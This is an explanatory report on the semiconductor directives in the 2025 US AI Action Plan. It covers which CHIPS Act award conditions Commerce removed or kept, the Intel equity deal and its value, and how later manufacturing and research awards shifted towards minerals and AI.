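# Semiconductor manufacturing directives in the 2025 US AI Action Plan

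## What did the plan ask of the Commerce Department, and what did it inherit?

*America's AI Action Plan*, released by the White House on 23 July 2025, is the Trump administration's strategy for artificial intelligence. It recommends actions for federal agencies under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. A short section in the infrastructure pillar, "Restore American Semiconductor Manufacturing", deals with factories that make semiconductors (chips), the components that process and store data in cars, phones, weapons and data centres. Under the 2022 CHIPS Act, the Department of Commerce pays companies part of the cost of building chip factories in the United States. The section sets out how Commerce should handle that money.

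### The wording

The plan's semiconductor section has one paragraph and two recommended actions. In the paragraph, the White House promised to revive the industry "without making bad deals for the American taxpayer" or burdening companies with "sweeping ideological agendas". Both phrases are criticisms of the Biden administration, which had signed nearly all the existing awards.

The first action says the "revamped CHIPS Program Office", the Commerce office that manages the manufacturing awards, should "continue focusing on delivering a strong return on investment for the American taxpayer". The White House did not define "return". It could mean cash for the Treasury from a share of profits or of the company itself, more private investment for each public dollar, or the factories and secure supply that Congress originally wanted. The choice matters to a company because handing over shares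 reduces its owners' stake, while promising to build a bigger factory does not. Some awards already included terms for a financial return. According to *Semiconductors* (2025), a report from GAO, the audit agency of Congress, Commerce had negotiated upside sharing for 27 of 40 projects, meaning that the company pays the government part of its profits above an agreed threshold.

In the same sentence, the White House asked the office to keep "removing all extraneous policy requirements" from CHIPS-funded manufacturing projects. It did not define "extraneous" either, and it gave no examples. The remark about ideological agendas is the closest hint, but officials could disagree about whether a rule on hiring or training is ideological or an ordinary part of project planning. One page later, in the workforce section, the White House asked Commerce to make industry-driven training "a core workforce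 component of its infrastructure investment programs". That passage does not mention the CHIPS Act, but it makes it hard to read "extraneous" as covering every condition about workers.

The last part of the action goes beyond the awards and calls for Commerce and other agencies to "streamline regulations that slow semiconductor manufacturing efforts". Again, the plan does not name specific rules. Its separate section on permitting mentions chip factories in the title, but four of the seven actions apply only to data centres and their power supply. The action most likely to help a chip factory is a general call to reduce regulations under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and similar laws.

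The other recommended action is for Commerce to review its semiconductor grant and research programmes so that they "accelerate the integration of advanced AI tools into semiconductor manufacturing". This means using AI to make chips, for example with software that searches for new materials or spots defects on a production line. The section does not favour factories that make AI chips, though summaries sometimes say it does. A plant making simple chips for cars would fit the wording as well as one making processors for data centres.

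Commerce was already doing work of this kind. Commerce OIG's *Commerce CHIPS Act Programs* (2025), a status report by the department's inspector general, describes a competition from October 2024 worth about $100 million. Teams were to develop semiconductor materials and processes using AI and autonomous experimentation, in which software plans and runs laboratory tests. In January 2025 the department also announced $285 million for a manufacturing institute, SMART USA, whose name refers to digital twins, or computer models of physical equipment and processes.

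Neither action comes with a deadline, a budget or a duty to report results.

### Legal force

In its introduction to the plan, the White House described the contents as "policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver". *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (McDermott Will & Schulte, 2025) called them "nonbinding policy goals". The plan gave chip companies no new rights or duties. White House recommendations carry weight with Commerce because the president can dismiss its secretary at will, but the department can act on them only within its existing powers.

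Commerce's power to change a condition depends on where the condition comes from. Only Congress can remove a condition written into the statute. Commerce needs the company's agreement to change a condition in a signed award, unless the contract provides otherwise. The department has the most discretion over its own notices and selection criteria, and over awards it has not yet signed.

Later practice followed this pattern. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a follow-up report, found that Commerce negotiated amendments with 14 award holders, including Intel, between January 2025 and April 2026. In October 2025 the department also rewrote and reopened one of its notices on its own authority. The award holders may not have had equal bargaining power in these negotiations, since a company still waiting for most of its money has good reason to be accommodating.

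### The CHIPS Act and how an award works

Congress acted because chip production had moved abroad. The US share of world manufacturing capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022, according to an industry report that GAO cites. By 2022, about three-quarters of chip manufacturing and packaging took place in Asia, and no US factory made leading-edge logic chips, the most advanced kind of processor, at commercial scale. A global shortage from 2020 to 2023 disrupted carmakers, medical equipment firms and others. A new factory can cost several billion dollars and take two to five years to start operating, and some foreign governments have supported their own chip industries for decades.

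A defence law for fiscal year 2021 created the incentive programme, and the CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022, funded it. Commerce received $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research, along with authority for up to $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees. The Act also created an investment tax credit worth 25% of spending on chip factories and equipment. Congress raised the credit to 35% in its 2025 budget law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The credit is separate from the awards, and the plan's instructions to the CHIPS Program Office do not cover it.

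Sixteen days after signing the Act, Biden told agencies how to carry it out. The White House's *Executive Order 14080* (2022) contains six priorities:

- protecting taxpayer resources, through "strong compliance and accountability measures"
- meeting economic, sustainability and national security needs
- securing long-term leadership in microelectronics
- drawing in private investment
- spreading benefits widely, including union jobs, opportunities for minority-, veteran- and women-owned businesses, and investment in disadvantaged communities
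- strengthening regional manufacturing and innovation

Biden also set up a White House steering council to coordinate the work. His order, too, put concern for the taxpayer first, which complicates the contrast the Trump administration later drew. The two administrations disagreed over what the other priorities should be. The phrase "ideological agendas" most likely refers to Biden's priorities on union jobs and disadvantaged communities, although some commitments to workers and communities come from the statute, not his order.

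Commerce set out how it would apply the law and the order in a notice of funding opportunity, which invites applications and states the conditions and selection criteria. It published the main notice in February 2023. A company filed a statement of interest, could send in a pre-application for feedback, and then submitted a full application. Officials judged the full application on six criteria: economic and national security, commercial viability, financial strength, technical readiness, workforce development and broader impacts. Security and economic value counted most. Commerce chose the funded projects from 103 applications, according to GAO.

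An applicant that passed this review received preliminary terms, a nonbinding memorandum giving the amount and form of the planned award. Officials then did due diligence, which Commerce OIG describes as checking the important facts in the application, identifying the main risks and deciding how far the parties could reduce them. Once this was done, the two sides negotiated a final contract. Commerce signed its first preliminary terms in December 2023 and announced its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after Congress provided the money.

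After signing a contract, a company receives most of its direct funding, which it does not have to repay, as it completes milestones. These are agreed steps such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. The company spends first, and Commerce reimburses it. Each project has an anticipated completion date for its milestones, which the company can miss without penalty. Milestones also have due dates, and a company that misses one loses the payment attached to that milestone. The whole project has a clawback date, after which the government may demand back money it has already paid, according to GAO. The original schedules ran from November 2024 to October 2033.

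### What the new administration took over

By the end of January 2025, Commerce had signed awards with 19 companies, worth up to $30.7 billion in direct funding and $5.5 billion in loans. The Congressional Research Service counts 40 projects, but GAO dates two of them to June 2025, which would make the January figure 38. Four companies were awarded more than four-fifths of the direct funding, according to the inspector general's figures.

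| Company | Direct funding, January 2025 ($ million) | Largest projects |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 7,865 | Arizona, Oregon, Ohio |
| Taiwan Semiconductor (TSMC) | 6,565, plus 5,000 in loans | Arizona |
| Micron | 6,165 | New York, Idaho |
| Samsung | 4,745 | Texas |
| Texas Instruments | 1,610 | Texas, Utah |
| GlobalFoundries | 1,587 | New York |
| Thirteen others | about 2,130, plus 500 in loans | various |

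Intel had a further award of up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to supply chips to the military and intelligence agencies. After that and administrative costs, about $4.6 billion of the $39 billion remained without a signed award. Commerce had provisionally allocated about $1.9 billion of this in 15 sets of preliminary terms, according to Commerce OIG. A new administration could most easily impose its own conditions on the money without signed awards.

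Most of the money committed in signed agreements had not yet been paid. Fierce Sensors, a trade publication, reported in 2025 that the Treasury had sent out only about $4 billion and suggested that the government might renegotiate how it paid out $35 billion or more. That overstates the government's legal freedom, since a company that meets its milestones has a contractual claim to payment. The $35 billion figure is more useful as a measure of how much companies stood to lose in a dispute.

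### From January to July 2025

President Trump first took a public position on the programme in an address to Congress on 4 March 2025, when he called the CHIPS Act a "horrible, horrible thing" and urged lawmakers to get rid of it and put the remaining money towards the national debt. He argued that tariffs would do more to bring factories to the United States. Congress did not repeal the Act.

The office that ran the awards was shrinking at the same time. SiliconANGLE's *Trump administration reportedly fires dozens of staffers from CHIPS Act office* (2025) relays a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that 60 of the office's 140 employees had left within about a week, reportedly including the chief investment officer. The White House did not explain in the plan what it meant by a "revamped" office, but the office had lost staff and changed management before July.

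On 31 March, in the White House's *Executive Order 14255* (2025), Trump told Commerce to create a United States Investment Accelerator within 30 days to help investors with projects above $1 billion deal with federal rules and permits. He also put the new body in charge of the CHIPS Program Office and ordered it to deliver "the benefit of the bargain for taxpayers" by negotiating "much better deals" than Biden's officials had. The administration had moved from asking for repeal to asking for better terms in less than four weeks. Reuters' *Trump sets up new office to manage CHIPS Act* noted that the White House gave no details of what it would negotiate, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump creates U.S. Investment Accelerator to manage CHIPS Act* pointed out that the order left open how existing contracts would be affected. Like Biden's order, Trump's applied only so far as existing law allowed.

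In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate Committee on Appropriations that the department could improve some of the contracts it had signed, and that federal funding of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate, according to the Congressional Research Service.

This history explains the word "continue" in the plan. Seeking a better return had been official policy since at least March, and the White House listed the Investment Accelerator in the permitting section as something it had already done. A change to an award after 23 July 2025 was therefore not necessarily a result of the plan. At least one award had changed before then. Commerce added $275 million to Micron's direct funding after the company announced a larger investment, and GAO's July figures already included the increase.

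## Which conditions on chip awards were removed, and which does the law still require?

Commerce could drop the childcare plans it had required from companies seeking large awards, because Congress had not mandated them, but the law still requires worker training and prevailing wages. The White House's call to remove "extraneous" requirements did not distinguish between conditions set by law and those added by Commerce.

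### Conditions set by Congress

Most of the statutory conditions are in *Semiconductor incentives*, the section of the U.S. Code that governs the manufacturing awards. To qualify, a company must show that it has made "commitments to worker and community investment", including training and education benefits that the company pays for and programmes that open jobs to economically disadvantaged people. The company also needs training commitments from local colleges or similar bodies, an offer of state or local incentives, and a plan to keep the factory running without further CHIPS money.

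Congress set no minimum for any of these conditions. A company could satisfy the law with a much smaller training programme than the Biden administration wanted, so Commerce can weaken the conditions considerably without removing them.

The law still requires contractors on CHIPS-funded construction sites to pay workers at least the prevailing wage, which is the rate the Labor Department determines for similar work in the area.

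Other statutory conditions limit how a company spends the award and where else it builds. The company cannot use award funds to pay dividends or buy back its listed shares, although this ban does not cover its other cash. For ten years after the award, it must not materially expand chip manufacturing in China or another "foreign country of concern". Congress exempted existing plants that make older chips, and new capacity for older chips that mainly serves the local market. A company that breaks the agreement and does not remedy the breach must normally repay the whole award.

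The law also requires Commerce to set target dates for starting and completing each project. If a company misses them, Commerce must recover a growing share of the award, up to the full amount. It can waive recovery only if it formally finds that the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause of the delay, and it must notify Congress.

The 2022 Act also contains a provision in tension with the plan's complaint about "ideological agendas". It requires the Commerce Department to assign staff to increase the participation of minority-owned, veteran-owned and women-owned businesses around each project, and to keep them in that role until the department has spent 95% of the money. The companies themselves have no duty under this provision, but it came from Congress, not from Biden's executive order.

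### Conditions added by Commerce

The added conditions come mainly from NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program* notice for chip factories, first published in February 2023. NIST is the standards agency within Commerce that houses the CHIPS Program Office. Any company asking for more than $150 million in direct funding had to submit a plan for giving factory and construction workers access to childcare. NIST considered this one way to meet the law's condition on job opportunities, because childcare helps disadvantaged people, particularly women, take the jobs. The law itself does not mention childcare.

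Applicants also had to write an "equity strategy" for recruiting and keeping a diverse workforce. For construction, NIST strongly encouraged project labor agreements, in which a builder and unions settle pay and working conditions before work starts. A company that did not commit to one had to submit a workforce continuity plan and show what else it had done to reduce the risk of delays. Upside sharing, another condition set by the department, applied to awards above $150 million, according to the Congressional Research Service.

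| Condition | Source | Position after the changes of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker training and jobs for disadvantaged people | Statute | Still required, with no minimum |
| Prevailing wages in construction | Statute | Still required |
| No award money for buybacks or dividends | Statute | Still required |
| Ten-year limit on expansion in China | Statute | Still required |
| Target dates, with recovery for delay | Statute | Still required, but Commerce redefined completion for Intel |
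| Childcare plan | Commerce | Removed from some awards; absent from the revised notice |
| Equity strategy | Commerce | Absent from the revised notice |
| Project labor agreement or continuity plan | Commerce | Agreements still encouraged; continuity plan absent from the revised notice |
| Upside sharing | Commerce | Removed or revised for a few projects |

### Amendments to signed awards

GAO found that nine of the 14 companies that amended their awards between January 2025 and April 2026 changed the terms of their workforce activities. The changes removed employee childcare requirements, gave companies more freedom to move funds between activities, and added detail on when to submit progress reports. GAO did not say how many of the nine made each change, so fewer than nine may have dropped the childcare requirements.

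The period began before the plan's release and ended after it. GAO dated Intel's amendment to August 2025 but did not date the other workforce changes, so some companies may have dropped their childcare terms months before the White House told Commerce to "continue" removing requirements.

Commerce removed upside sharing from two projects and revised it for a third, so most of the 27 projects with such clauses in July 2025 appear to have kept them. Commerce had designed upside sharing to encourage honest profit forecasts rather than to raise money, so removing it need not conflict with the demand for a better return. A company could win a larger award by understating its expected profits, but it might then have to pay back some of any profits above its forecast. The clause mainly influences forecasts made before Commerce sets the amount of an award. Removing it afterwards still weakens the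 incentive for later applicants, who may expect the same treatment.

Two companies changed milestone dates for three projects. One added a milestone and moved some interim dates, but its project is still due to finish on the original date. The other delayed two projects by two years and moved their clawback dates back as well. It told GAO it wanted to make room for a new project elsewhere that it could bring into operation sooner. This delay was a business choice, and the statutory waiver covers only delays that a company could not foresee or control. GAO treated the new dates as an ordinary amendment and did not discuss the waiver.

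Another amendment let a company move its project to another site in the same state. GAO did not name the company, but the description fits Amkor, which moved its planned packaging plant to a different site in Peoria, Arizona, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The two funding notices

NIST has issued two notices for the manufacturing programme, the one for chip factories described above and one for companies that supply the industry with materials and equipment. The factory notice closed to new applications in June 2024. In October 2025 the department revised and reopened the supplier notice, also titled *CHIPS Incentives Program*, and accepted initial proposals until 1 November 2026. The supplier notice had covered only projects costing less than $300 million. The revision opened it to projects of any size, though NIST warned that it was unlikely to fund any below $20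 million.

The revised text contains no requirement for a childcare plan, equity strategy or workforce continuity plan. Applicants must instead make their workforce strategy consistent with two of Trump's 2025 executive orders, one on skilled trades and one against what the administration considers illegal discrimination in the name of diversity. The text's list of programme aims follows one that Congress wrote into the law, but leaves out the inclusion of disadvantaged people and small businesses. NIST could omit this aim because Congress's list is a non-binding opinion about how Commerce should spend the money.

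The October revision must have added those orders to the notice. The other differences are harder to date, because the supplier notice covered smaller projects from the start and may never have matched the factory notice on every point.

Many of the provisions about workers remain. Applicants still have to assess their workforce needs and explain how they will recruit, train and keep staff and ensure job quality. NIST repeats the statutory conditions on training for disadvantaged people and on prevailing wages. It also still "strongly encourages" project labor agreements where they are practicable and cost effective, which suggests that "extraneous" does not cover everything unions favor.

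The selection criteria changed less than the surrounding text. Both notices have six criteria, including workforce, and differ mainly in the last one. In the factory notice, the last criterion is broader impacts, such as plans to use small or disadvantaged suppliers. In the supplier notice, it is whether the project needs federal money to be viable in the United States. The supplier notice also combines community investment with workforce.

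Commerce did not rewrite the factory notice. GAO found that the old criteria, including broader impacts, still applied to two awards made under it after July 2025. For the revised supplier notice, officials told GAO that some earlier guidance to applicants no longer applied because it referred to the previous administration's priorities.

### Intel's amended award

Intel's contract changed the most. Under the November 2024 version, Intel was to receive $7.865 billion for six projects as it completed milestones. By August 2025 it had received $2.2 billion. Intel and the government then agreed to exchange the rest of the award for shares, and Commerce rewrote the contract.

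The amendment removed every milestone that Intel had not yet reached. Commerce agreed instead to treat each project as complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion, the full amount of the award, on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce considered all six projects complete on the day it amended the award. Intel no longer has to report progress on the old milestones. The amendment also removed profit sharing and most of the workforce terms.

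Commerce paid the remaining $5.7 billion early. *Intel amends CHIPS Act deal with US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report by Singh and Shepardson, listed the restrictions that stayed. Intel may not use the funds for dividends or buybacks, enter certain deals that would change who controls the company, or expand in certain countries. The limits on buybacks and foreign expansion correspond to conditions Congress had already imposed. The section of the U.S. Code on chip awards has no rule about changes of control, so Commerce seems to have kept that restriction by choice.

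In exchange, the government received three things:

- 274.6 million shares, issued at once
- a further 158.7 million shares held in escrow, which Intel will release as the government pays it for the Secure Enclave programme
- warrants to buy up to 240.5 million more shares under certain conditions

The shares issued and those in escrow total 433.3 million, a 9.9% stake. In exchange, the government committed $8.9 billion, or about $20.50 a share, combining the $5.7 billion with $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave. The warrants would let the government buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company ceased to own at least 51% of its contract manufacturing business, which makes chips for other companies. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, described the stake as an incentive to keep that business. Commerce had removed the conditions that tied payment to construction and added one that makes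 it expensive for Intel to give up majority ownership of its contract manufacturing business.

Intel's planned factory in Ohio illustrates how much the government gave up. In February 2025 Intel delayed the opening from 2026 to 2030, and in July it told local media that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. Under the original contract, if Intel had cancelled, it would have lost the payments attached to the unmet milestones and might have had to repay money it had already received. In August Commerce declared the project complete. Intel was still building the factory in June 2026, but the award no longer gives it a financial reason to finish.

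Commerce tied completion to spending, which is difficult to reconcile with the purpose of the statutory deadlines, even if it satisfies their wording. Congress required Commerce to recover money from projects that miss their completion dates, but that section of the law does not define completion. Commerce's definition removed the circumstances in which it would have to ask for the money back, without a finding that the delays were beyond Intel's control. According to the Congressional Research Service, Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress or the administration could void the arrangements.

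The law requires the Commerce Department's inspector general to audit whether award holders have carried out their worker and community commitments by the target date for completion. The inspector general must still audit Intel, but will have fewer contract terms to check.

### Do conditions slow down factories?

The argument for removing conditions is that each one takes time. A company must write a plan, officials check it, and lawyers then turn it into contract terms. One applicant complained in 2024 that the process had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected". The Congressional Research Service accepts that fewer criteria could mean less due diligence and faster decisions, but adds that cutting criteria may increase risk and weaken accountability.

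Supporters of the conditions argue that they are part of getting a plant open, because it needs staff to produce anything. Training creates technicians, and childcare lets more people take shift work or construction jobs. In their view, a company that neglects the conditions saves a few months when applying but loses more time later.

The Congressional Research Service identified four main reasons why companies had changed their construction or production schedules: uncertainty about federal funding, labour shortages, weak or strong customer demand, and environmental review. Its account relies largely on company announcements and press reports. It may understate the burden of the award conditions, because companies negotiating with Commerce had reason to be careful about what they blamed in public.

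The case for cutting conditions is strongest where companies delayed projects over funding. Samsung put off full production at its factory in Taylor, Texas, from 2024 to 2025 while it waited for an award. TSMC delayed its second Arizona factory by at least a year, citing uncertainty about its award as one reason. Fewer conditions might have shortened both delays. They could not have helped GlobalFoundries, which was reported in January 2022 to be holding back construction plans until Congress passed the CHIPS Act. Commerce had not written any conditions by then.

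The change of policy and the loss of staff probably explain later delays better than childcare plans do. All 19 companies with awards by January 2025 had gone from preliminary to final terms in less than a year. In June 2026, 12 others had been waiting for more than a year, even though the administration was by then removing conditions. Two of them, Bosch and Powerex, had received awards by mid-July. NIST as a whole shrank from 3,894 employees in 2024 to 3,203 in 2026.

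TSMC delayed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers skilled enough to install chipmaking equipment. It proposed bringing workers from Taiwan, and local construction unions objected. The two sides settled in December 2023. TSMC reportedly agreed to support a training programme, and the unions accepted some specialists from abroad. When Micron moved the opening of its first New York factory from 2028 to late 2030, the county government blamed shortages of labour and supplies.

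These cases support the argument for training, but they offer much less support for childcare, which can't fix a shortage of experienced equipment installers. Childcare might still help with ordinary recruitment and retention, but the Congressional Research Service offers no evidence either way. The federal training money has also had little time to work. Commerce set aside $293 million for workforce development at 13 companies, and by April 2026 it had paid out $11.2 million of this kind of funding to four companies, according to GAO.

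Intel attributed its Ohio delay to business needs and the wider market. TSMC reportedly moved production at its second Arizona factory forward from 2028 to 2027, and an executive cited demand for AI chips. Award conditions have little to do with either decision. If a company has too few customers, it will not speed up construction just because Commerce has excused it from a childcare plan.

The evidence suggests that added conditions probably lengthened the wait for awards, but that removing them from signed contracts does little to speed up construction. By that stage the company has already written its plans and Commerce has reviewed them.

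### Environmental review

The fourth cause of delay lies mostly outside the awards. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, which can include large grants, before deciding on them. Congress removed much of this requirement for CHIPS awards before the plan, in the Building Chips in America Act of October 2024. An award no longer triggers this review if work on the project began by the end of 2024, if the support is a loan or loan guarantee, or if direct funding covers no more than 10% of the project's cost. The law also lifts the separate review for effects on historic sites.

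The 10% test fits the administration's preference for smaller federal shares. NIST had expected most awards to cover 5% to 15% of capital spending, so some would have failed the test. Any new project funded at Lutnick's preferred level of 4% or less would pass.

The exemption covers only Commerce's decision to provide money. To fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands at its New York site, Micron needed a Clean Water Act permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which required its own environmental review. Micron reportedly pushed back its schedule in 2024 after federal officials commented on its plans to limit the damage. Work started in January 2026, and Micron then faced a lawsuit and calls from residents for binding commitments on wetlands and toxic chemicals. The White House's general call to reduce regulation under the Clean Water Act could affect permits like this one, but Commerce cannot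 waive them by amending an award.

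## How did Commerce seek a return, and did the money move towards AI?

A chip award can bring more private investment for each federal dollar, a financial gain for the government, or more chip production in the United States, but an award that achieves one of these may not achieve the others. Intel's amended award has given the government a large paper profit but also released the company from its construction milestones.

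### The 4% yardstick

Lutnick preferred direct federal funding to be "4% or less" of a project's total cost, so that companies would contribute more of their own money. Of 40 projects awarded funding by the Biden administration, only two had direct funding of 5% or less of their expected capital spending, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Samsung was due to receive about $4.7 billion for Texas projects expected to cost $37 billion, or 12.8% of the cost. To lower that share to 4%, it would have to increase its investment to about $119 billion or accept an award of about $1.5 billion. It had announced neither by July 2026.

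TSMC and Micron brought their awards below 4% of planned investment by announcing larger investments. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) gives TSMC's planned US spending as $165 billion, and the company's $6.565 billion award is just under 4% of that. Micron's direct funding rose to $6.44 billion with the extra $275 million, so its planned investment must exceed $161 billion. Neither company gave up any award money. The Congressional Research Service found no award that Commerce had publicly reduced or cancelled, so the return is entirely spending that companies have promised.

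Those promises are only loosely binding. Payments depend on milestones for the projects in the contract, and GAO describes no amendment that ties payments to the larger totals. TSMC or Micron could probably delay or drop some of the extra spending and still collect their awards if they finished the funded projects. They may also have planned some of the extra spending anyway, because demand for AI chips was growing and Trump was promoting tariffs as a reason to build in the United States.

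Measuring an award as a percentage of a company's investment also leaves out the investment tax credit, now worth 35% of qualifying spending. If a company adds $1 billion of qualifying investment, that percentage falls, but the company can claim up to $350 million more from the Treasury. If the award is 4% of investment, the figure Lutnick used, the credit could be worth almost nine times as much as the award.

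### The value of the Intel stake

The government took its Intel stake in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants. The stake was worth about $44.6 billion on 15 July 2026, according to GAO. Intel's share price had fallen from its June record by then, and it fell much further in the autumn. The November price below comes from Phillips (2026), *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, and the December price comes from International Business Times (2026), *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains*.

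| Date | Intel share price | Value of 433.3 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (agreed price) | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| 22 June 2026 (record close) | $140.94 | $61.1 billion |
| 15 July 2026 | $102.99 | $44.6 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4 billion |
| 3 December 2026 | $63.06 | $27.3 billion |

The price dropped again on 4 December, to $59.70 by midday. These values include the shares placed in escrow.

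At the 3 December price, the stake was worth $18.4 billion more than the grants exchanged for it. Trump wrote at the time of the deal that the United States had paid nothing for the shares. That is fair if Intel would have met its milestones and collected the grants anyway, because the government then gave up only contract terms. But Intel's delays in Ohio suggest that it would have missed some milestones, in which case the government could have kept part of the $5.7 billion it paid early.

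The gain is not good evidence that the award policy worked. Nvidia bought 214.8 million Intel shares at $23.28 in a deal that closed in December 2025. By early November its $5 billion stake was worth about $12 billion, according to Phillips, so a private investor without an award programme did almost as well. The chip companies Arm and Marvell also reached record prices in June and then lost more than half their value. Intel's worst fall, 29% in a day, came after the company issued a financial forecast. On 4 December chip shares fell together after a report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing.

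Government backing may have contributed to the rise by making Intel look safer to investors and customers, but a higher share price does not mean that Intel has built more factories. The government also still holds its shares, and selling almost a tenth of the company would probably push the price down.

The government also has little say as a shareholder. It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, with a few exceptions, according to *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, an LPE Project critique of the deal. The critique objects that the government gave up the oversight it had through milestones and gained none through votes.

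### Equity as a condition of new awards

After the Intel deal, Commerce began to consider equity when it set the size of awards. GAO found that it had not done so for earlier awards. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, received $277 million in direct funding and gave the government shares valued at the same amount. It also received a $1.3 billion loan and gave warrants valued at about $302 million in return. The company's existing owners gave up part of the business in exchange for the direct funding, so it was economically closer to a share purchase than a grant.

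Vulcan Elements and affiliates of Crucible Metals also gave equity in exchange for their awards, and an existing award holder that GAO did not name agreed to provide a warrant. Commerce has not asked every recipient for shares. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it, and GAO reported no equity from Bosch or Powerex, which applied during the Biden administration.

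The legal basis for taking shares is in dispute. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the company's board and Commerce in a Delaware state court in March 2026, calling the deal illegal and "extortionary". Commerce moved the case to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

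Court documents from the case, summarised from a WIRED report in *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026), show how Commerce got its terms. The administration paused Intel's remaining grants in March 2025. In August a Commerce lawyer, David Shapiro, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, and the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants.

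Laura Taylor-Kale, a former assistant secretary of defence, welcomed the lawsuit. In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* (2026), she counted about 30 government deals with companies and accused the administration of stretching federal law to justify taking ownership. A ruling that Commerce lacked the power to take Intel's shares could therefore affect other companies, but the court could also dismiss the case without deciding that question.

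Intel's case is unusual because it came under pressure when it already had a signed contract. USA Rare Earth agreed to give up shares before it had any right to the money. Newer award holders in that position have a weaker claim of coercion, but this does not settle whether Commerce may take equity at all. The department's position looks stronger for research awards, because Congress told it to set up an investment fund for chip start-ups.

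A hearing is due on 10 December 2026. Intel disclosed in August 2025 that a court could void the deal. If that happens, the government could lose its shares and the paper gain on them.

### Payments and progress on factories

Factory construction is closer to what Congress wanted from the programme, but the payments are a weaker measure of it than their size suggests. By April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42% of the direct funding it had awarded. Intel received $7.865 billion (60%) of this, mostly through the amended contract, which no longer tied payment to construction. All the other companies together had received about $5.2 billion.

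Milestones are a better guide for those companies. GAO found that 11 of them had been paid for completing 24 milestones. They had finished about half by the anticipated date and all by the contractual due date. Another 125 milestones were still in progress, of which nine were past their anticipated dates but none was past its due date.

The projects outside Intel therefore appear to be broadly on schedule, but most of the work is still to come. The due dates are also lenient, since they allow for some delay and Commerce can agree to move them, as it did for two projects. Many milestones come before production, so the 24 completed milestones are not a count of factories making chips.

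### New manufacturing awards

Commerce signed manufacturing awards with five companies between August 2025 and mid-July 2026. Smith (2026) reported the last large award, to Bosch, on 15 July in *Commerce Signs $225M CHIPS Funding Deal With Bosch for Silicon Carbide Plant*.

| Company | Direct funding ($ million) | Project | Equity for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Rare Earth | 277, plus 1,300 in loans | Mine and processing plant in Texas; metal and magnet plants in Oklahoma and South Carolina | Shares and warrants |
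| Bosch | 225 | Silicon carbide power chips in California | None reported |
| Crucible Metals | 210 | Refinery for critical minerals in Tennessee | Yes, from affiliates |
| Vulcan Elements | 50 | Magnet plant in North Carolina | Yes |
| Powerex | 3 | Packaging of power chips in Pennsylvania | None reported |

About 70% of the $765 million in direct funding went to minerals and magnets, and none went to leading-edge AI chips. Bosch and Powerex make power chips, which control and convert electricity. The mineral projects came through the revised supplier notice and qualify because they are meant to supply materials for the chip industry.

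The older awards did far more for AI. About 59% of the funding awarded by January 2025 was for leading-edge logic chips and another 20% for leading-edge memory, according to the Congressional Research Service. By July 2026 Commerce had committed 89% of the manufacturing money available outside Secure Enclave, leaving about $3.8 billion for new priorities.

In October 2026 Commerce also agreed with GlobalFoundries to reallocate up to $955 million of the company's existing award to its plants in Malta, New York, and Burlington, Vermont. Semiconductor Today's *GlobalFoundries’ CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment* lists the products as silicon photonics (which moves data with light), silicon-germanium chips, and silicon interposers (which connect several chips in one package). All three are useful in data centres, so the amendment moved manufacturing money towards AI infrastructure.

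GlobalFoundries agreed to increase its investment in the two sites to $5 billion, but the reallocated money alone is about 19% of that, almost five times Lutnick's yardstick. The total award did not grow, so the money must have come from another part of it, probably the funding for the second factory the company had planned in Malta since 2021. If so, Commerce gave up some future capacity in exchange for upgrades the company could finish sooner.

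### New research awards

AI is more prominent in the separate $11 billion research programme. In September 2025, two months after the plan, Commerce issued a new call for proposals, listing AI among its main interests along with quantum technology, biotechnology and several other fields. Commerce also warned that companies might have to provide a return in the form of shares, warrants, royalties or rights to their inventions.

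| Date | Recipients | Amount ($ million) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to June 2026 | SandboxAQ | 500 | AI for developing chipmaking materials |
| May to June 2026 | I-Pulse | 250 | Silicon carbide chips for harsh environments |
| May to June 2026 | xLight | 150 | New light source for the machines that print chips |
| By July 2026 | Nine preliminary awards | about 2,000 | Quantum computing |
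| July 2026 | Seven letters of intent | 874 | Components for AI and other advanced computing |
| October 2026 | Four letters of intent | 389 | Power chips and materials |

SandboxAQ's award most closely matches the plan's second action, which asked for more use of AI tools in chip manufacturing. The company will use AI to search for new materials. Its targets include catalysts, batteries, magnets without rare earths, and chemicals free of PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants, according to Jamison (2026), in *SandboxAQ Wins $500M CHIPS Award for Semiconductor R&D*. Some of these have uses well beyond chips. The work is laboratory research, so a factory would still have to test and adopt any new material.

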